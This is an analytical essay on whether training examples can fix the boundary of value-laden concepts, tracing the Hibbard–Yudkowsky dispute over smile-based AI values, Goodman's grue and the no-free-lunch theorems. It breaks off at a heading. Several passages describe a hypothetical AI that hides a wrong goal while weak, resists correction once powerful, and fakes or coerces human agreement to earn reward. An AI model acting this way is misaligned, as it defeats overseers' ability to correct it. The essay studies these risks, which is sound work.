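# Whether training examples can fix the boundary of a value-laden concept

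## Hibbard's smile proposal and the terms of the dispute

A computer program can learn a concept from examples. A programmer who cannot write down a rule for what a smile looks like can collect photographs, label each one as a smile or not a smile, and run a procedure that searches for a rule that fits the labels. Since the early 2000s, people who study the safety of advanced artificial intelligence have disagreed about whether an AI could learn a concept like happiness this way, since its meaning depends on what people care about. The examples would show situations that people have already encountered, but an AI with great power over the world could create new ones, and the learned concept would have to classify those correctly too.

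The dispute began with Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who proposed in 2001 that engineers give intelligent machines their values by training them to recognise human happiness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a group concerned with making advanced AI safe, replied that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces.

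### The 2001 proposal

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the periodical *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard (2001) expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years and far more intelligent ones shortly after. The familiar proposal for keeping people safe from them was Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the rules from his 1942 fiction that forbid a robot to harm a human being. Hibbard thought laws were the wrong tool because any law is ambiguous and applying it requires judgement, and he disliked the idea of a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes.

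Hibbard drew on the way animals learn. An animal repeats what brings it food and avoids what brings it pain. Researchers use the term "reinforcement" for the way such outcomes encourage or discourage a behaviour. Learning this way requires a standard for sorting outcomes into good and bad. Hibbard wanted the machine's standard to be human happiness, so that its basic emotion would be "unconditional love for all humans".

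Under Hibbard's proposal, engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the finished recogniser into more intelligent machines as the source of their reinforcement, positive when people were happy and negative when they were not. The more intelligent machines would also learn to make predictions, much as investors' programs predict the prices of securities, so they could work towards people's future happiness as well as their present happiness. Hibbard suggested adding predicted health and wealth to the list of values.

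Hibbard warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by letting unhappy people die. He preferred the model of a mother who values each child and puts her effort where a child needs it. He also thought it dangerous for the machine to have any interests of its own, even a wish for human company, since people might want to be left alone. But all of these warnings concern what a machine does with its measurements of happiness. He gives no similar warning about the recogniser in the column, and he doesn't discuss whether what it had learned to detect would still be happiness in a world very unlike the one that supplied its examples.

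### What training on smiles can establish

Hibbard's recogniser is a classifier, a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to a category, such as "smile". To train one, people label example photographs with the correct category. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs match the labels.

A perfect match proves little, because the program may have only stored the answer for each photograph and be useless on new ones. Careful trainers therefore keep back some of their labelled photographs as a held-out test set and run the finished program on those. If it does well, it has learned something that carries over to new faces, since a program that had only memorised answers would do badly.

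Suppose a smile classifier is trained and tested only on one photographer's portraits of office workers. A high test score is then good evidence about further portraits of the same kind, but not much evidence about a marble bust, a cartoon or a face in a funhouse mirror. These are out of distribution, meaning that they come from a different range of situations than the training examples. The classifier may still get them right, but Yudkowsky stressed in his 2008 blog post *Magical Categories* that past success stops being a statistical guarantee as soon as the context differs at all.

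What the trainers are after is the whole extension of "smile": everything the concept applies to, including cases nobody has yet seen. The line between what falls under the concept and what does not is its boundary. Now take two candidate concepts. One covers the smiling faces of living people, and the other covers any upturned curve below a pair of eyes, in flesh or in ink. On the office portraits the two give the same answers, in the training set and the test set alike. They disagree about a smiley-face badge. No score on the portraits can reveal which of them the program has learned, and this is underdetermination, the situation in which several concepts fit all the examples but disagree about other cases. (There are in fact vastly more than two that fit.)

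The program will still classify the badge one way or the other. The labels do not settle which, so the answer depends on the program's inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one concept over others that fit the same examples. This bias may come from the program's design or from its training procedure. A classifier that relies on outlines might count the badge as a smile, while one trained on the same portraits and labels but relying more on skin texture might not. Both fit their training examples. Whether either is wrong about smiles depends on what the trainers wanted, which the portraits only partly record.

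### The objection in *Global Catastrophic Risks*

Yudkowsky published his objection in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. The chapter distinguishes two ways an attempt to build a benevolent AI might fail. In a philosophical failure, the builders aim at the wrong thing, such as bringing about their favourite political system, so that success would help nobody. In a technical failure, the code runs exactly as written but does something its programmers did not expect. Yudkowsky used Hibbard's proposal as his example of technical failure.

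Yudkowsky introduced it with a story about the US Army. Researchers wanted a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting numerical connections, to spot camouflaged tanks. They took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each set. It then classified the other 100 photographs correctly. But when the Pentagon tested the network on its own photographs, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

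The story may well be untrue. Yudkowsky wrote in a footnote that he could find no first-hand report of it, so it is not evidence of what networks do. It does illustrate how a faulty classifier can pass a held-out test even when no one has been careless in the ordinary sense. In the story, the researchers kept some photographs back for testing, but the weather coincided with the correct label in both the training and test photographs, so the test could not reveal that the classifier was relying on the weather.

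Yudkowsky then turns from tanks to smiles. He asks whether a network that had learned to separate smiling human faces from frowning ones would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling person. He also asks whether, if a superintelligent AI had that network hard-wired as its values, the galaxy would end up "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". The second question is less whimsical than it looks, because if a picture counts as a smile, a machine able to build things molecule by molecule could produce smiles far more easily by making pictures than by making human beings contented.

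Yudkowsky then argued that the makers of an AI might not discover that it had learned the wrong concept while it was weak, because the only smiles it could bring about then may be those of people whose tasks it had done well. An AI whose concept is "smiling people" would behave the same as one whose concept is "smile-shaped things", and the makers would be pleased with either. The difference would show only once the AI could manufacture smile-shaped things. By then, he argued, it may also be able to resist correction, and it will probably succeed if it is smarter than its makers.

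If the concept an AI has learned is wrong only in cases that arise once the AI is powerful, its makers would see a long run of good behaviour during development and encounter the error only when they could no longer repair it.

This thought experiment depends on assumptions that a reader may reject, including that a single fixed classifier supplies the AI's values and that the AI goes from harmless to uncontrollable with no intermediate stage at which people could notice the mistake. Hibbard had already dropped the fixed classifier by the time the chapter appeared.

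### Agreement in place of a fixed recogniser

In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, a short paper for a symposium in October 2004, Hibbard still wanted human happiness to be the only value behind a machine's actions in the world, but he changed his proposal for the recogniser. He wrote that ordinary training on labelled examples could produce a static recogniser, but that it would be safer for the recogniser to keep learning, because the world changes and would change faster under the influence of intelligent machines.

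Hibbard described two sets of learning processes that run together. One set learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and people's agreement reinforces it. The other learns how to act, and happiness reinforces it, as judged by the first set's current criteria. If people began wearing masks that hide the mouth, a recogniser hard-wired in 2001 would find almost nobody smiling. Under the revised design, people would disagree with the recogniser's classifications, and it would learn to read their eyes or voices. Hibbard compared this to how people keep revising their reading of others' expressions throughout their lives.

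In the paper, Hibbard also answers some of the column's concerns about how happiness is added up. He wanted the machine to weight long-term happiness heavily, so that it would not give people immediate pleasure that led to later misery. He thought unhappiness should probably count for much more than happiness. He also suggested that the machine might keep counting people after they die, at the most unhappy value possible, so that an unhappy person's death would not improve the total.

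Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the old design and the new one. In an email to Hibbard on 12 June 2006, he replaced the molecular smiley faces with molecular loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!", because the machine would also have to recognise agreement and might fake that too. *Magical Categories* has a stranger version, in which the AI mass-produces things resembling programmers who declare that hydrogen atoms are happiness, since hydrogen atoms are easy to make.

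This seems right, but it gives the revision too little credit. Continuing feedback does handle new cases that arrive gradually, while people can still say no, and many new cases arrive that way. It helps less with a case that first arises when the machine can already produce agreement without asking anyone. The design is also circular in a way that neither man dwelt on. It counts the agreement of those the system currently recognises as human, so a mistake about who is human would corrupt the feedback meant to correct it.

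### From the mailing lists to the blog posts

The dispute began five years before the chapter appeared in print, with Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, dated 9 May 2003, which faulted the Singularity Institute for neglecting the political process in making AI safe. Yudkowsky answered on 29 May on SL4, a mailing list where both men wrote, and part of his message survives in Hibbard's reply of the next day. Yudkowsky wrote that a machine that valued happiness in faces, voices and body language could satisfy itself with quintillions of tiny mannequins, and that it would "appear to work" until it was physically able to replace people with them. The chapter makes the same central argument, with smiley faces instead of mannequins.

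In June 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft of the chapter and asked for corrections. Hibbard first responded on 5 June, objecting that he had never proposed networks like the Army's, that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any human and would not be fooled by smiley faces, and that the 2004 paper had superseded the passage under attack. Yudkowsky replied the next day that he had singled out Hibbard because the book's editors wanted him to quote named people. Most people who made the same mistake, he said, had made it in conversation or by email, but Hibbard had published it in a journal. He maintained that the fault lay in learning from labelled examples generally, not in one old network.

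Hibbard replied on 7 June that the examples failed for trivial reasons and showed no general problem. He asked whether Yudkowsky was alleging a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness. Yudkowsky answered on 12 June that he meant friendliness. He said a superintelligence could certainly tell a smiley face from a human face, but he doubted it would classify the two as its makers intended. By then Hibbard had repudiated hard-wired recognition and asked Yudkowsky to quote the 2004 paper instead. Yudkowsky declined and offered a footnote. He said the paper contained no paragraph an outsider could follow as easily.

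Hibbard's last message, of 15 June, argued that a sufficiently intelligent learner would classify things as the human consensus does. He also conceded that he did not believe anyone could prove that an AI, including one built to his own designs, would stay friendly forever, and he thought "more likely" was about the best that could be achieved. He put the correspondence online with his *Reply to AIRisk* (2006). The published chapter carries the promised footnote, which mentions the two-layer design and cites both men's replies.

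Yudkowsky returned to the subject on 24 August 2008 with two blog posts. *Unnatural Categories*, summarised by MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Unnatural Categories*, concerns categories whose boundaries people draw according to what matters to them, such as who counts as alive. *Magical Categories* criticises a single sentence from Hibbard's email of 5 June, in which he told Yudkowsky not to assume a machine that fails at distinctions trivial to any human.

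Yudkowsky argues that labelled examples do not determine the boundary, and that the boundary people want depends on values the learner does not share and the examples do not fully convey. Hibbard argues that a learner capable enough to be dangerous can also draw the boundary where humans do, provided it is reinforced for classifying things as humans do. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who took up the problem later, holds that a concept formed in one range of situations may have no settled boundary in another, so a person or method has to extend it deliberately as situations change.

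## The counting argument that examples fit too many concepts

Yudkowsky bases the first half of *Magical Categories* on the number of concepts a learner has to choose among. He counts the ways to sort a set of photographs, and the number is too large to picture. The same argument works with three yes/no attributes, where a short table can list every concept that fits the examples.

### Three attributes and 256 concepts

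Suppose a learner can detect only whether an object is smile-shaped, whether it is human-sized and whether it is living. It can then distinguish 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of object. A smiling person has all three attributes, and a molecular smiley face has only the first. A concept here is any way of sorting the eight kinds into those that count and those that don't. A concept can include or exclude each kind, so there are 2^8 = 256 concepts.

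The trainers now show the learner some smiling people and label them positive. They also show it frowning people, wardrobes, cats and teacups, which cover the four kinds that are not smile-shaped, and label them negative. The learner has never seen the other three kinds: a life-sized marble statue with a smile, a colony of bacteria grown in the shape of a smile, and the molecular smiley. A concept can include or exclude each of these and still match every label, so 2^3 = 8 concepts fit the examples.

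| Rule that fits all the labels | Marble statue | Bacterial colony | Molecular smiley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile-shaped, human-sized and living | no | no | no |
| Smile-shaped and human-sized | yes | no | no |
| Smile-shaped and living | no | yes | no |
| Smile-shaped, and human-sized or living or both | yes | yes | no |
| Smile-shaped | yes | yes | yes |
| Smile-shaped, except living things of other sizes | yes | no | yes |
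| Smile-shaped, except human-sized things that are not living | no | yes | yes |
| Smile-shaped, and either both human-sized and living or neither | no | no | yes |

The molecular smiley, the statue and the colony each count as a smile under four of the eight rules. Whatever the labels are, exactly half of the rules that fit them include any given unlabelled kind, because each rule that includes that kind can be paired with one that excludes it and agrees about everything else. Even if the trainers label seven of the eight kinds, two rules still fit, and they disagree about the eighth.

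### From eight kinds of object to photographs

A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. The number of ways to sort those images into smiles and non-smiles is 2^(2^65,536). Each labelled image rules out half of the remaining concepts, so a million labelled images reduce the exponent, 2^65,536, by only a million. A learner with no preference among concepts would need the label of every possible image to narrow them to one, which would leave no new images to classify. Yudkowsky concluded that learning from labelled examples is "almost entirely a matter of inductive bias".

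His earlier post, *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (2008), explains how a bias helps, using an example adapted from Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning*. A program must learn which days are good for tennis from the sky (sunny, cloudy or rainy) and whether the air is warm, the humidity high and the wind strong. That gives 24 kinds of day and 2^24, or 16,777,216, possible concepts. If the program is limited to rules that require particular values for some attributes and ignore the others, such as "warm air and high humidity", only 109 concepts remain. Adding a fifth attribute, the temperature of the water, raises that to 325, and nine examples could still be enough to find the right one if each rules out about half of the remaining concepts. However, these rules cannot express "sunny or warm", so the program could never learn that concept if it were the right one.

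If the smile learner is restricted in the same way, only four rules in the table remain: "smile-shaped" alone, or with human size, life or both added. The molecular smiley counts as a smile under one of the four. If the trainers then label one marble statue as not a smile, they eliminate the two rules that don't require life, and the learner will reject the molecular smiley without having seen one. An unrestricted learner given the same statue would learn nothing about the smiley, which would still be in half of its remaining concepts. A label can affect how a learner classifies cases outside the examples only if the learner has a bias, and the extent of that effect depends on the bias.

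For this reason, 2^(2^65,536) is a poor measure of the danger. Nearly all of those concepts are arbitrary sets of images that can't be described more briefly than by listing them, and no sensible learner will settle on one. The argument has force if a bad rival survives among the rules that a learner would seriously consider. One does in the small example, where "smile-shaped" is the shortest rule in the table and counts the molecular smiley as a smile.

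### The two datasets and the shadow

Yudkowsky's own illustration also uses a plausible rival concept. His first dataset has three smiles, labelled positive, and eight negative examples: four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car. The AI then becomes a superintelligence and meets eleven new, unlabelled things: a smile, two frowns, two cats, two galaxies, two nanofactories (plants that build things molecule by molecule) and two molecular smiley faces.

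There are 2^11 = 2,048 ways to sort the second dataset into positives and negatives, and all of them are compatible with the labels on the first. Yudkowsky needs only two of them for his argument, neither of which is unreasonable. One counts only the new smile as positive, and the other also counts the two molecular smileys.

As with the office portraits, the labels settle neither which of them the AI will choose nor which is correct. Yudkowsky points out that an image of 65,536 pixels has no 65,537th bit to mark it as a positive example. (His names for the items, such as "Smile_4", hide this a little, because a reader who sees the name has already done the classifying.)

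He describes the trainers' concept as casting a "shadow" on the data when they label it. The learner gets only the shadow, and several concepts can cast the same one, just as a tin can lit from one end casts the same round shadow as a ball. More light from that direction sharpens the circle but doesn't help distinguish the can from the ball, while a lamp at the side would. Adding more portraits of smiling people is like adding light from the same direction. Adding the marble statue is like adding the lamp at the side, because it separates being smile-shaped from being alive.

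Trainers can add statues and smiley-face badges to the examples, but Yudkowsky objects that such repairs cover only the cases people have imagined, and he thinks people have not imagined most of the borderline cases a superintelligence could bring about. His objection is slightly too strong, since the restricted learner needed only one statue to correctly classify a smiley that was not among its examples. But it succeeded because the restriction happened to suit the concept the trainers had in mind.

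### What a held-out test certifies

Suppose developers hold back 1,000 labelled examples from the same source as the training set, and the classifier labels all of them correctly. If the examples are independent draws from that source, the developers can be about 95 per cent confident that the classifier will make fewer than three mistakes per thousand on further draws.

However, the guarantee covers only the average error over the source, and a kind of object that never appears there doesn't affect that average. A rule that misclassifies every molecular smiley can still have an error rate of zero on a source without them. All eight rules in the table would score perfectly on 1,000 cases from such a source, or on a million. Passing development tests therefore shows that a classifier works on the developers' own mix of cases, but it cannot show that the boundary is correct.

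A test from another source can do better if it includes cases on which the rules that fit the training examples disagree. In the story of the Army's tank detector, the Pentagon's own photographs included such cases because tanks and cloudy weather no longer went together.

### The tank detector that probably never existed

The tank story is the only example in *Magical Categories* of a network that learned the wrong rule, and it probably never happened. Gwern's web essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992 that contradict one another on almost every detail. The versions differ on whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, and on whether the network relied on clouds, the angle of the shadows, or an accident in developing the film. Nobody who tells the story was there, and the citations lead only to other people who had heard it.

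Gwern traces the tank story to a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, which people repeated until they took it for a finding. Fredkin told Yudkowsky in a 2013 email that he had attended a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, on a network that could detect tanks in a picture. He had suggested there that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Gwern guesses that the talk concerned work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who built a tank recogniser for the Army in the early 1960s. Their group was already processing its images to remove overall brightness, so the recogniser probably could not have failed in the way the story describes. But the Army classified the final reports, and nobody published a rebuttal.

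The counting argument is unaffected, since it never used the story as a premise, but the essay no longer has any evidence that learners go wrong in practice. Real cases exist. Thomas Dietterich's insect classifier, for example, relied on bubbles in the alcohol that held the specimens. But such cases have to be searched for, and they don't show how common the failure is. Gwern thinks the legend exaggerates the problem, because modern image networks train on large and varied collections, often with the brightness deliberately altered, and a system that keeps learning on the job gets new examples from its own mistakes.

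Gwern would rather people worried about AI systems that pursue the wrong objective, a problem that no amount of representative data can fix. Separating that problem from gaps in the data makes sense for most classifiers, but not for Hibbard's 2001 design. There the classifier is the objective, so a gap in the training photographs becomes an error in the machine's goal. The machine's mistakes also wouldn't supply corrective examples in time if, as Yudkowsky supposed, the first molecular smiley appeared only after the machine had become too powerful to correct.

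### Goodman's "grue"

Nelson Goodman described this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954), long before there were image classifiers, and called it the new riddle of induction. Given some future time *t*, an object is "grue" if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence fits both descriptions equally well, but the first leads us to expect that emeralds first examined after *t* will be green, and the second that they will be blue.

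According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, Goodman held that whether a word's definition needs a date depends on which words one treats as basic. This was his answer to the obvious objection that "grue" is a trick word because its definition includes a date. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic words would need a date to define "green", as grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise. The two vocabularies are symmetrical, so nothing in their grammar or meaning marks one as the right one for making predictions.

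The same thing happens in the table of smiles. "Smile-shaped" is the shortest rule there only because smile shape was on the list of basic attributes. If the list had instead included "smile on a living person", that would have been the shortest rule, and "smile-shaped" would have needed a longer definition. Telling a learner to prefer simple concepts does not determine what it will learn unless someone also fixes the terms in which it measures simplicity.

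Goodman's solution was that people prefer "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that they have used it, or words that cover the same things, in many more past predictions. This describes what people do without trying to justify it. It also helps little in training a smile classifier, which starts with no such history unless its makers supply one. Smiles are in one respect a harder case than emeralds, because "smile-shaped", unlike "grue", is an everyday concept, which people use when they say that the Mona Lisa is smiling.

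### What the no-free-lunch theorems assume

The counting argument also has a formal counterpart in machine learning, the no-free-lunch theorems that David Wolpert and others published in the 1990s. People often summarise them as a proof that all learning algorithms are equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) explain them in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. The task is to predict which bowls are tasty, so there are again eight kinds and 256 concepts. An algorithm sees six kinds with their labels and has to guess the other two. Four of the 256 concepts fit the labels it has seen. Whatever it guesses, it gets both remaining kinds right under one of these concepts, one right under two, and neither right under the last. Averaged over the four, every algorithm is therefore wrong half the time.

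The result assumes that only mistakes on cases outside the training data count, whereas most of learning theory also counts mistakes on cases already seen. It also assumes that all mistakes are equally bad, which fits the smile problem poorly. If wrongly accepting a molecular smiley is far worse than wrongly rejecting a harmless new smile, a learner that rejects everything unfamiliar does better on average than one that guesses. Finally, the theorem applies only to algorithms that take in nothing but data.

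The most controversial assumption is that the average gives every possible truth the same weight, which is the same as counting each row of the smile table equally. In 1995 R. Bharat Rao and colleagues objected that this describes a universe in which learning is impossible. They have a point, because under equal weights the labels on six bowls carry no information about the other two.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says he uses equal weights as a tool and denies ever advocating them as a description of the world. He uses them to show that anyone who prefers one algorithm to another is assuming something about which problems will come up. Knowing that the real world has some structure isn't enough to justify the preference, since a different structure would favour a different algorithm. He applies this even to cross-validation, the practice of choosing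 among algorithms by how well they do on held-back data. A scientist who always chose the worst performer would do just as well on average over all possible problems. Wolpert maintains that no one has yet formalised the assumption that makes choosing the best performer better.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that Wolpert has the burden of proof backwards and that he needed to justify the equal weights. They keep a weaker claim that doesn't depend on those weights, which is that any algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another such algorithm does well. Yudkowsky's argument needs only this weaker claim. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard methods do not work from data alone, because the user also supplies a model, which is a set of candidate rules, and so supplies the bias. A good choice of model can help a lot. Goldblum and colleagues (2023),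 in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, cite results showing that a preference for simple labellings is enough for learning whenever the true labelling is simple.

### From "may" to "will"

The counting argument proves that data alone cannot fix a concept's boundary. If every concept is allowed, labels on some cases leave all the others open, and whatever settles those comes from the learner or the people who built it. A larger dataset doesn't change this unless it contains every case.

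The counting argument does not show that real learners choose wrongly. The molecular smiley is a smile under half of the eight surviving concepts, but that does not mean a trained network has a 50 per cent chance of classifying it as one, because no useful network weights the concepts equally. A network's bias might favour one concept so heavily that it always rejected the smiley, or always accepted it. Yudkowsky wrote only that the bias "may not match what the user has in mind".

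The count applies to children as much as to the network. A child who learns the word "smile" has seen a tiny fraction of possible faces, and superexponentially many concepts fit what she has seen, yet she ends up agreeing with adults about nearly every new case. So the count alone shows only that a learner may go wrong. To show that an AI will go wrong, Yudkowsky needs a reason why its bias would differ from a child's in the cases that matter. The reason he gives is that people use human values, mostly without noticing, when they decide what counts as a smile.

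## The argument that some boundaries depend on human values

Yudkowsky makes this argument in *Unnatural Categories*. He starts with the question of whether a tree makes a sound when it falls in an empty forest, and answers that it depends on why someone wants to know. A nearby seismograph will register the fall, so the tree makes a sound for someone reading seismographs, but not for someone studying how human brains respond to noise. People often draw boundaries to make predictions, and experience shows which boundaries predict better. But they draw some boundaries to separate good outcomes from bad ones, and where those lie depends on which outcomes they prefer. Yudkowsky calls a category "unnatural" if its boundary depends sensitively on the values of whoever draws it.

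### Two poisons

Poison seems like an ordinary scientific category, but the difficulty in defining it lies in deciding what counts as dying. We can't tell what hemlock and cyanide have in common just by looking at them beside carrots and water. We have to find out what a dose does to a human body. (Even then the definition needs care, because a harmless substance can also kill by crushing someone.) Poisons vary chemically, but a simple test seems to settle which substances belong in the category: give the substance to a person and see whether the person dies.

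Yudkowsky imagines one poison that withers a kidney and another that destroys nearly all the neurons in the brain, leaving just enough for the body to keep breathing while a hospital feeds it. Both poisons destroy an organ and leave the body breathing, but he expects people to call the kidney poison dangerous and the brain poison fatal. He concludes that people separate the two because they care much more about brains than about kidneys, and they want the word "fatal" to mark the outcomes they most need to avoid.

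The example is a little loose, because an observer who cared nothing for human welfare might draw the line in the same place just to predict behaviour. A person with one kidney will still answer questions tomorrow, and a person without a working brain won't. A poison that destroyed both kidneys would make a better comparison. Its victim would depend on a dialysis machine, much as the victim of the brain poison depends on a feeding tube, but nobody thinks of dialysis patients as dead. Grouping patients by whether they depend on machines is useful for prediction, and so is grouping them by whether they can think, so we can't decide from predictive usefulness alone which of these facts should determine who counts as dead. Contrary to Yudkowsky's verdict, a person who still breathes and whose brain stem still works is alive under US law.

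### Terri Schiavo and the ancient Greeks

The brain poison example is closely based on the real case of Terri Schiavo, a woman in Florida who collapsed in 1990 and suffered severe brain damage. She could still breathe, and a feeding tube kept her alive. Her husband wanted doctors to remove the tube, but her parents did not. She died in 2005, after her husband won a long court battle.

To Yudkowsky, whether this was murder depended on whether Schiavo was still a person. Experiments could answer many other questions about her, such as what a DNA test would show or whether she could solve a mathematics problem, but they could not show whether she was a person unless people first agreed on which facts mattered. Yudkowsky therefore objected to people presenting a moral argument as a definition, whether they said that she simply was a person because she had human DNA or that she simply was not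 because her cerebral cortex had wasted away.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky used the Schiavo case to argue against learning from labelled examples. He imagined training an AI on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece. He argued that no number of these pictures would hold any information about whether switching off Schiavo's life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece lay breathing in a hospital bed with most of their brain gone. The people labelling the pictures would never have to weigh breathing against thinking, so their views on that question could not affect any label.

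The point is easiest to see with two attributes, breathing unaided and being able to think. The Greek pictures show people who have both and people who have neither. Schiavo could breathe unaided but, on most accounts, could not think. A conscious polio patient in an iron lung can think but can't breathe unaided. The rules "alive if breathing unaided" and "alive if able to think" both match every Greek picture, but they disagree about both patients.

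The problem so far is ordinary underdetermination, but Schiavo's case adds the possibility that the labellers had no answer to record. The trainers who labelled the office portraits would have rejected a smiley-face badge at once if anyone had shown them one, although their labels didn't record this. The people labelling the Greek pictures may never have settled how to treat a case like Schiavo's, so a learner could reconstruct exactly how they sorted every picture and still not find an answer about feeding tubes.

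The claim depends on how little the dataset contains, and pictures with one-word labels are an extreme case. A dataset that also included Greek tragedies, medical writings and laws on homicide would reveal a good deal about why people cared whether someone was alive, and a learner could reason from that to some view of the Schiavo case.

### Paperclips as a final goal

Unsurprisingly, "person" depends on values. Yudkowsky's more interesting example is "paperclip". We can test a strange object by seeing whether it holds papers together, and if we doubt that they are papers, we can try writing on them. These tests are good enough because hardly anyone values paperclips for their own sake, so if the object holds the papers, it doesn't matter what we call it.

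Yudkowsky imagines people who do value paperclips for their own sake and who build an AI to fill the universe with them. They train it on examples, including near misses such as staples and gluesticks, and it passes further tests. They then make the learned concept its goal. Once it is powerful, the AI finds that it can make paperclip shapes out of a few molecules, a possibility its makers had never considered. Yudkowsky supposes that if they had, they would have agonised for a while and decided that these were not real paperclips. Testing whether the shapes could hold paper wouldn't have settled the matter, since holding paper was never what they valued. The AI can measure a molecular paperclip in every possible way without learning what they would have decided.

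A concept can therefore become unnatural because of the purpose someone uses it for. This also happens with smiles. Yudkowsky points out that a person sorting artworks might find it obvious that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. But Hibbard wanted to describe what a superintelligence should bring about, and a painted smile would not count for that purpose.

The obvious repair, having the AI ask its makers what counts as a paperclip and see whether they say yes, creates new boundaries to fix. If the AI's goal is now to obtain a yes, the words "ask", "me" and "say 'Yes'" each need a boundary too. Yudkowsky only hints at this, by repeating those words in quotation marks. It is unclear whether an AI that drugs the person first has asked, whether a simulated copy of the programmer is "me", or whether a recording of the programmer's voice counts as someone saying yes. These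 questions hardly ever come up in ordinary life, but they would for a powerful AI looking for the easiest way to get a yes. Hibbard's plan to let people's agreement correct the recogniser had the same weakness.

This is a good objection to making the yes itself the goal, but a much weaker one to an AI that asks because it wants to find something out and has no stake in the answer. *Value-laden*, a later article that restates the 2008 idea, itself relies on asking. Its example is an AI that must cure cancer without important side effects. A 5 per cent rise in a thyroid hormone probably matters little, but a 5 per cent rise in serotonin that changes the patient's mood matters a great deal, and nothing in the chemistry marks the difference. The article suggests telling the AI to minimise side effects of every kind and to ask a human operator about any that remain. "Any side effect" covers more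 than "important side effect", but it should be easier to learn because it doesn't depend on what people care about.

### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky never laid his argument out formally. It can be put like this:

1. People draw the boundaries of some concepts partly according to what they value.
2. When a new kind of case arises, they may bring in values that played no part in how they sorted earlier cases.
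3. Labelled examples carry information only about what affected the labels.
4. So labelled examples may leave the new case open, however many there are.
5. A learner that does not share people's values may not settle open cases as people would.
6. So a learner can match every example and still draw a boundary that people would reject.

Values clearly affect some boundaries. *Value-laden* gives the example of two people who agree about everything vodka does to the body but disagree about whether it is a poison. It is less clear how sensitive most boundaries are to values. People with very different values agree that a body buried for a week is dead, and they could hardly talk to one another if every difference in values changed the boundaries of their words. Yudkowsky's examples are all borderline cases, which is reasonable because his worry is about a machine that might fill the galaxy with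 such cases.

Schiavo's case gives some support to the claim that new cases bring in new values, but people may instead have applied an old value to new facts that medicine had created. Perhaps they had always cared more about thought and experience than about breathing, and had seldom had to choose between them. That would make a learner's task easier, because an old value leaves evidence in whom people mourn and what they write, though that evidence need not appear in the labels on a set of photographs.

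The claim about labels is close to a truism, since nobody can recover a consideration from the labels alone if it would not have changed any of them. To learn it, the learner needs something besides labels, such as the reasons behind them.

The step from different values to different classifications is the weakest in the argument. A learner can know what people value without valuing it, as a historian can explain what a medieval monk would have counted as sacrilege without sharing the monk's religion. *Value-laden* is more careful here, since it says only that the learner needs a lot of complicated information about human goals. It says that an AI can work out what a substance does to the body "by staring very intelligently at biological data", but can't work out that way whether the substance is a poison. That is right about biological data, but what humans want is also a fact about the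 world, and an AI can study that too. Hibbard's belief that a capable learner would classify things as people do amounts to rejecting the step from different values to different classifications.

### Davis on drawing categories by preference

Zack Davis (2021), in *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception*, argues that even if values help to draw boundaries, people may not put them wherever they like. Davis's imagined opponent would accept slightly more awkward categories for some moral benefit, and compares categories to countries, whose borders can take any shape that suits people. Davis replies that the comparison fails because people use categories to make predictions. Hearing that an animal is a dolphin leads us to expect fins and a tail. Moving the boundary of "dolphin" changes what we should expect, and usually makes our predictions worse.

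In one of Davis's examples, a player has to guess a hidden whole number from 1 to 8, each equally likely, and the penalty is the square of the error. With no information, the best guess is 4.5 and the average penalty is 5.25. Learning whether the number is odd or even reduces the average penalty only to 5, while learning whether it is in the lower or upper half reduces it to 1.25. Each clue rules out half of the numbers, but the second leaves numbers that are closer together.

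Davis thinks people who insist on a worse grouping are often trying to make someone else predict badly. For example, a dealer might deliver 40 gold bars and 40 silver ones with a receipt for 60 gold and 20 silver. Whether the dealer lied or uses "gold" to include silver bars with odd serial numbers, the buyer receives the same metal and the same receipt.

Even so, Davis allows values a role. In the guessing game, a good grouping put numbers of similar size together, but a player who needed to know whether the objects would divide into pairs would find it more useful to separate odd numbers from even ones. What people care about determines which features they compare, and the facts then determine which boundary works best. Poisons form a compact group when compared by their effects on human health, but a scattered one when compared by molecular structure. (The theobromine in chocolate is harmless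 to people in normal amounts but can kill a dog.) Similarly, a molecular smiley is close to a real smile when compared by a curve detector, but very far from one by the standards of human morality.

So Davis's objection narrows Yudkowsky's claim without refuting it. It also suggests that some unnatural categories are easier to learn than they seem. Once an AI has grasped that "poison" concerns human health, it can use biology to classify chemicals that nobody has yet made. This doesn't work for the Schiavo case, because people disagreed about which features to compare, and Davis admits that the mathematics can't help them.

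### Whether moral concepts have a descriptive shape

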